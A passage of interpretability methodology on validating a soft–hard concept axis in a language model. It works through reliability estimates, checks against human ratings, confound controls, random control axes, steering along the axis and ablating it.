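**Two sets of pairs.** Each set could have ten pairs, such as soft–hard, squishy–firm, limp–stiff and pliable–rigid. The two sets should come from different topics, perhaps one from fabrics and bedding and the other from food and building materials, because a shared topic would make the axes agree for the wrong reason. Suppose their cosine is 0.5. That is no reason to give up, because averaging more pairs reduces random error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises when a measure gets longer, two axes with 20 pairs each should have a cosine of

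$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{1+0.5}\approx 0.67$$

If the two axes have a cosine near zero, the pairs have no common contrast and adding more of them won't help.

To test an axis on held-out words, a researcher could ask about 20 people to rate 200 words that weren't used to build it, then correlate the ratings with the words' positions on the axis. The question should ask how soft or hard the thing is to the touch, so that raters don't judge difficulty instead. Very different things, such as pillows and anvils, are easy to order, so the researcher should also report the correlation within a narrower category, such as foods. Suppose the correlation over all 200 words is 0.55. Random error in the axis can't explain the whole gap between 0.55 and 1, since an axis with a reliability of 0.67 could still reach a correlation of about √0.67, or 0.82. The rest must come from errors shared by the word pairs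 that define the axis, or from a difference between what the axis measures and what the raters judge.

People tend to like soft things, so an axis that measures pleasantness could partly predict hardness ratings. A partial correlation can check for this by holding good–bad ratings fixed. If good–bad ratings correlate at −0.4 with hardness ratings and at −0.5 with axis scores, the correlation between axis scores and hardness ratings falls from 0.55 to 0.44, so most of it remains. The same calculation works for other scales, such as weak–strong. Difficulty needs its own check because "hard" can also mean "difficult". Exams and riddles have no physical hardness, so if "exam" and "riddle" score as harder than "wood", the axis partly measures difficulty.

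**Unrelated prompts.** The researcher could build 200 control axes, each from the average of 20 differences between unrelated prompts of similar length. If only three match the hardness ratings at least as well as the real axis does, the probability of a control axis doing so is about 4 in 201, or 2%. If 40 do, a correlation of 0.55 is not unusual for a control axis in this model. The steering test needs the same control axes, with pushes of the same length.

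**Steering.** The researcher can push the activations of words such as "mattress" in both directions along the axis and ask the model whether the thing is soft or hard. Half of the questions should give the two answers in reverse order, in case their order affects the model's choice. The researcher should measure the effects in log odds and report both the average effect and the share of words that move the wrong way, as Tan and colleagues' results show. The researcher should then test the same pushes on other scales, such as kind–cruel, good–bad and easy–difficult. Some effect on kind–cruel is expected, because people's ratings of softness and kindness overlap. A larger effect on good–bad than on soft–hard would suggest that the axis has the wrong name.

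To test whether the model also depends on the axis, the researcher can remove the component along it from the model's activations and prompt the model about the same words again. If the model still separates pillows from bricks as well as before, it can distinguish hard objects from soft ones without this direction.
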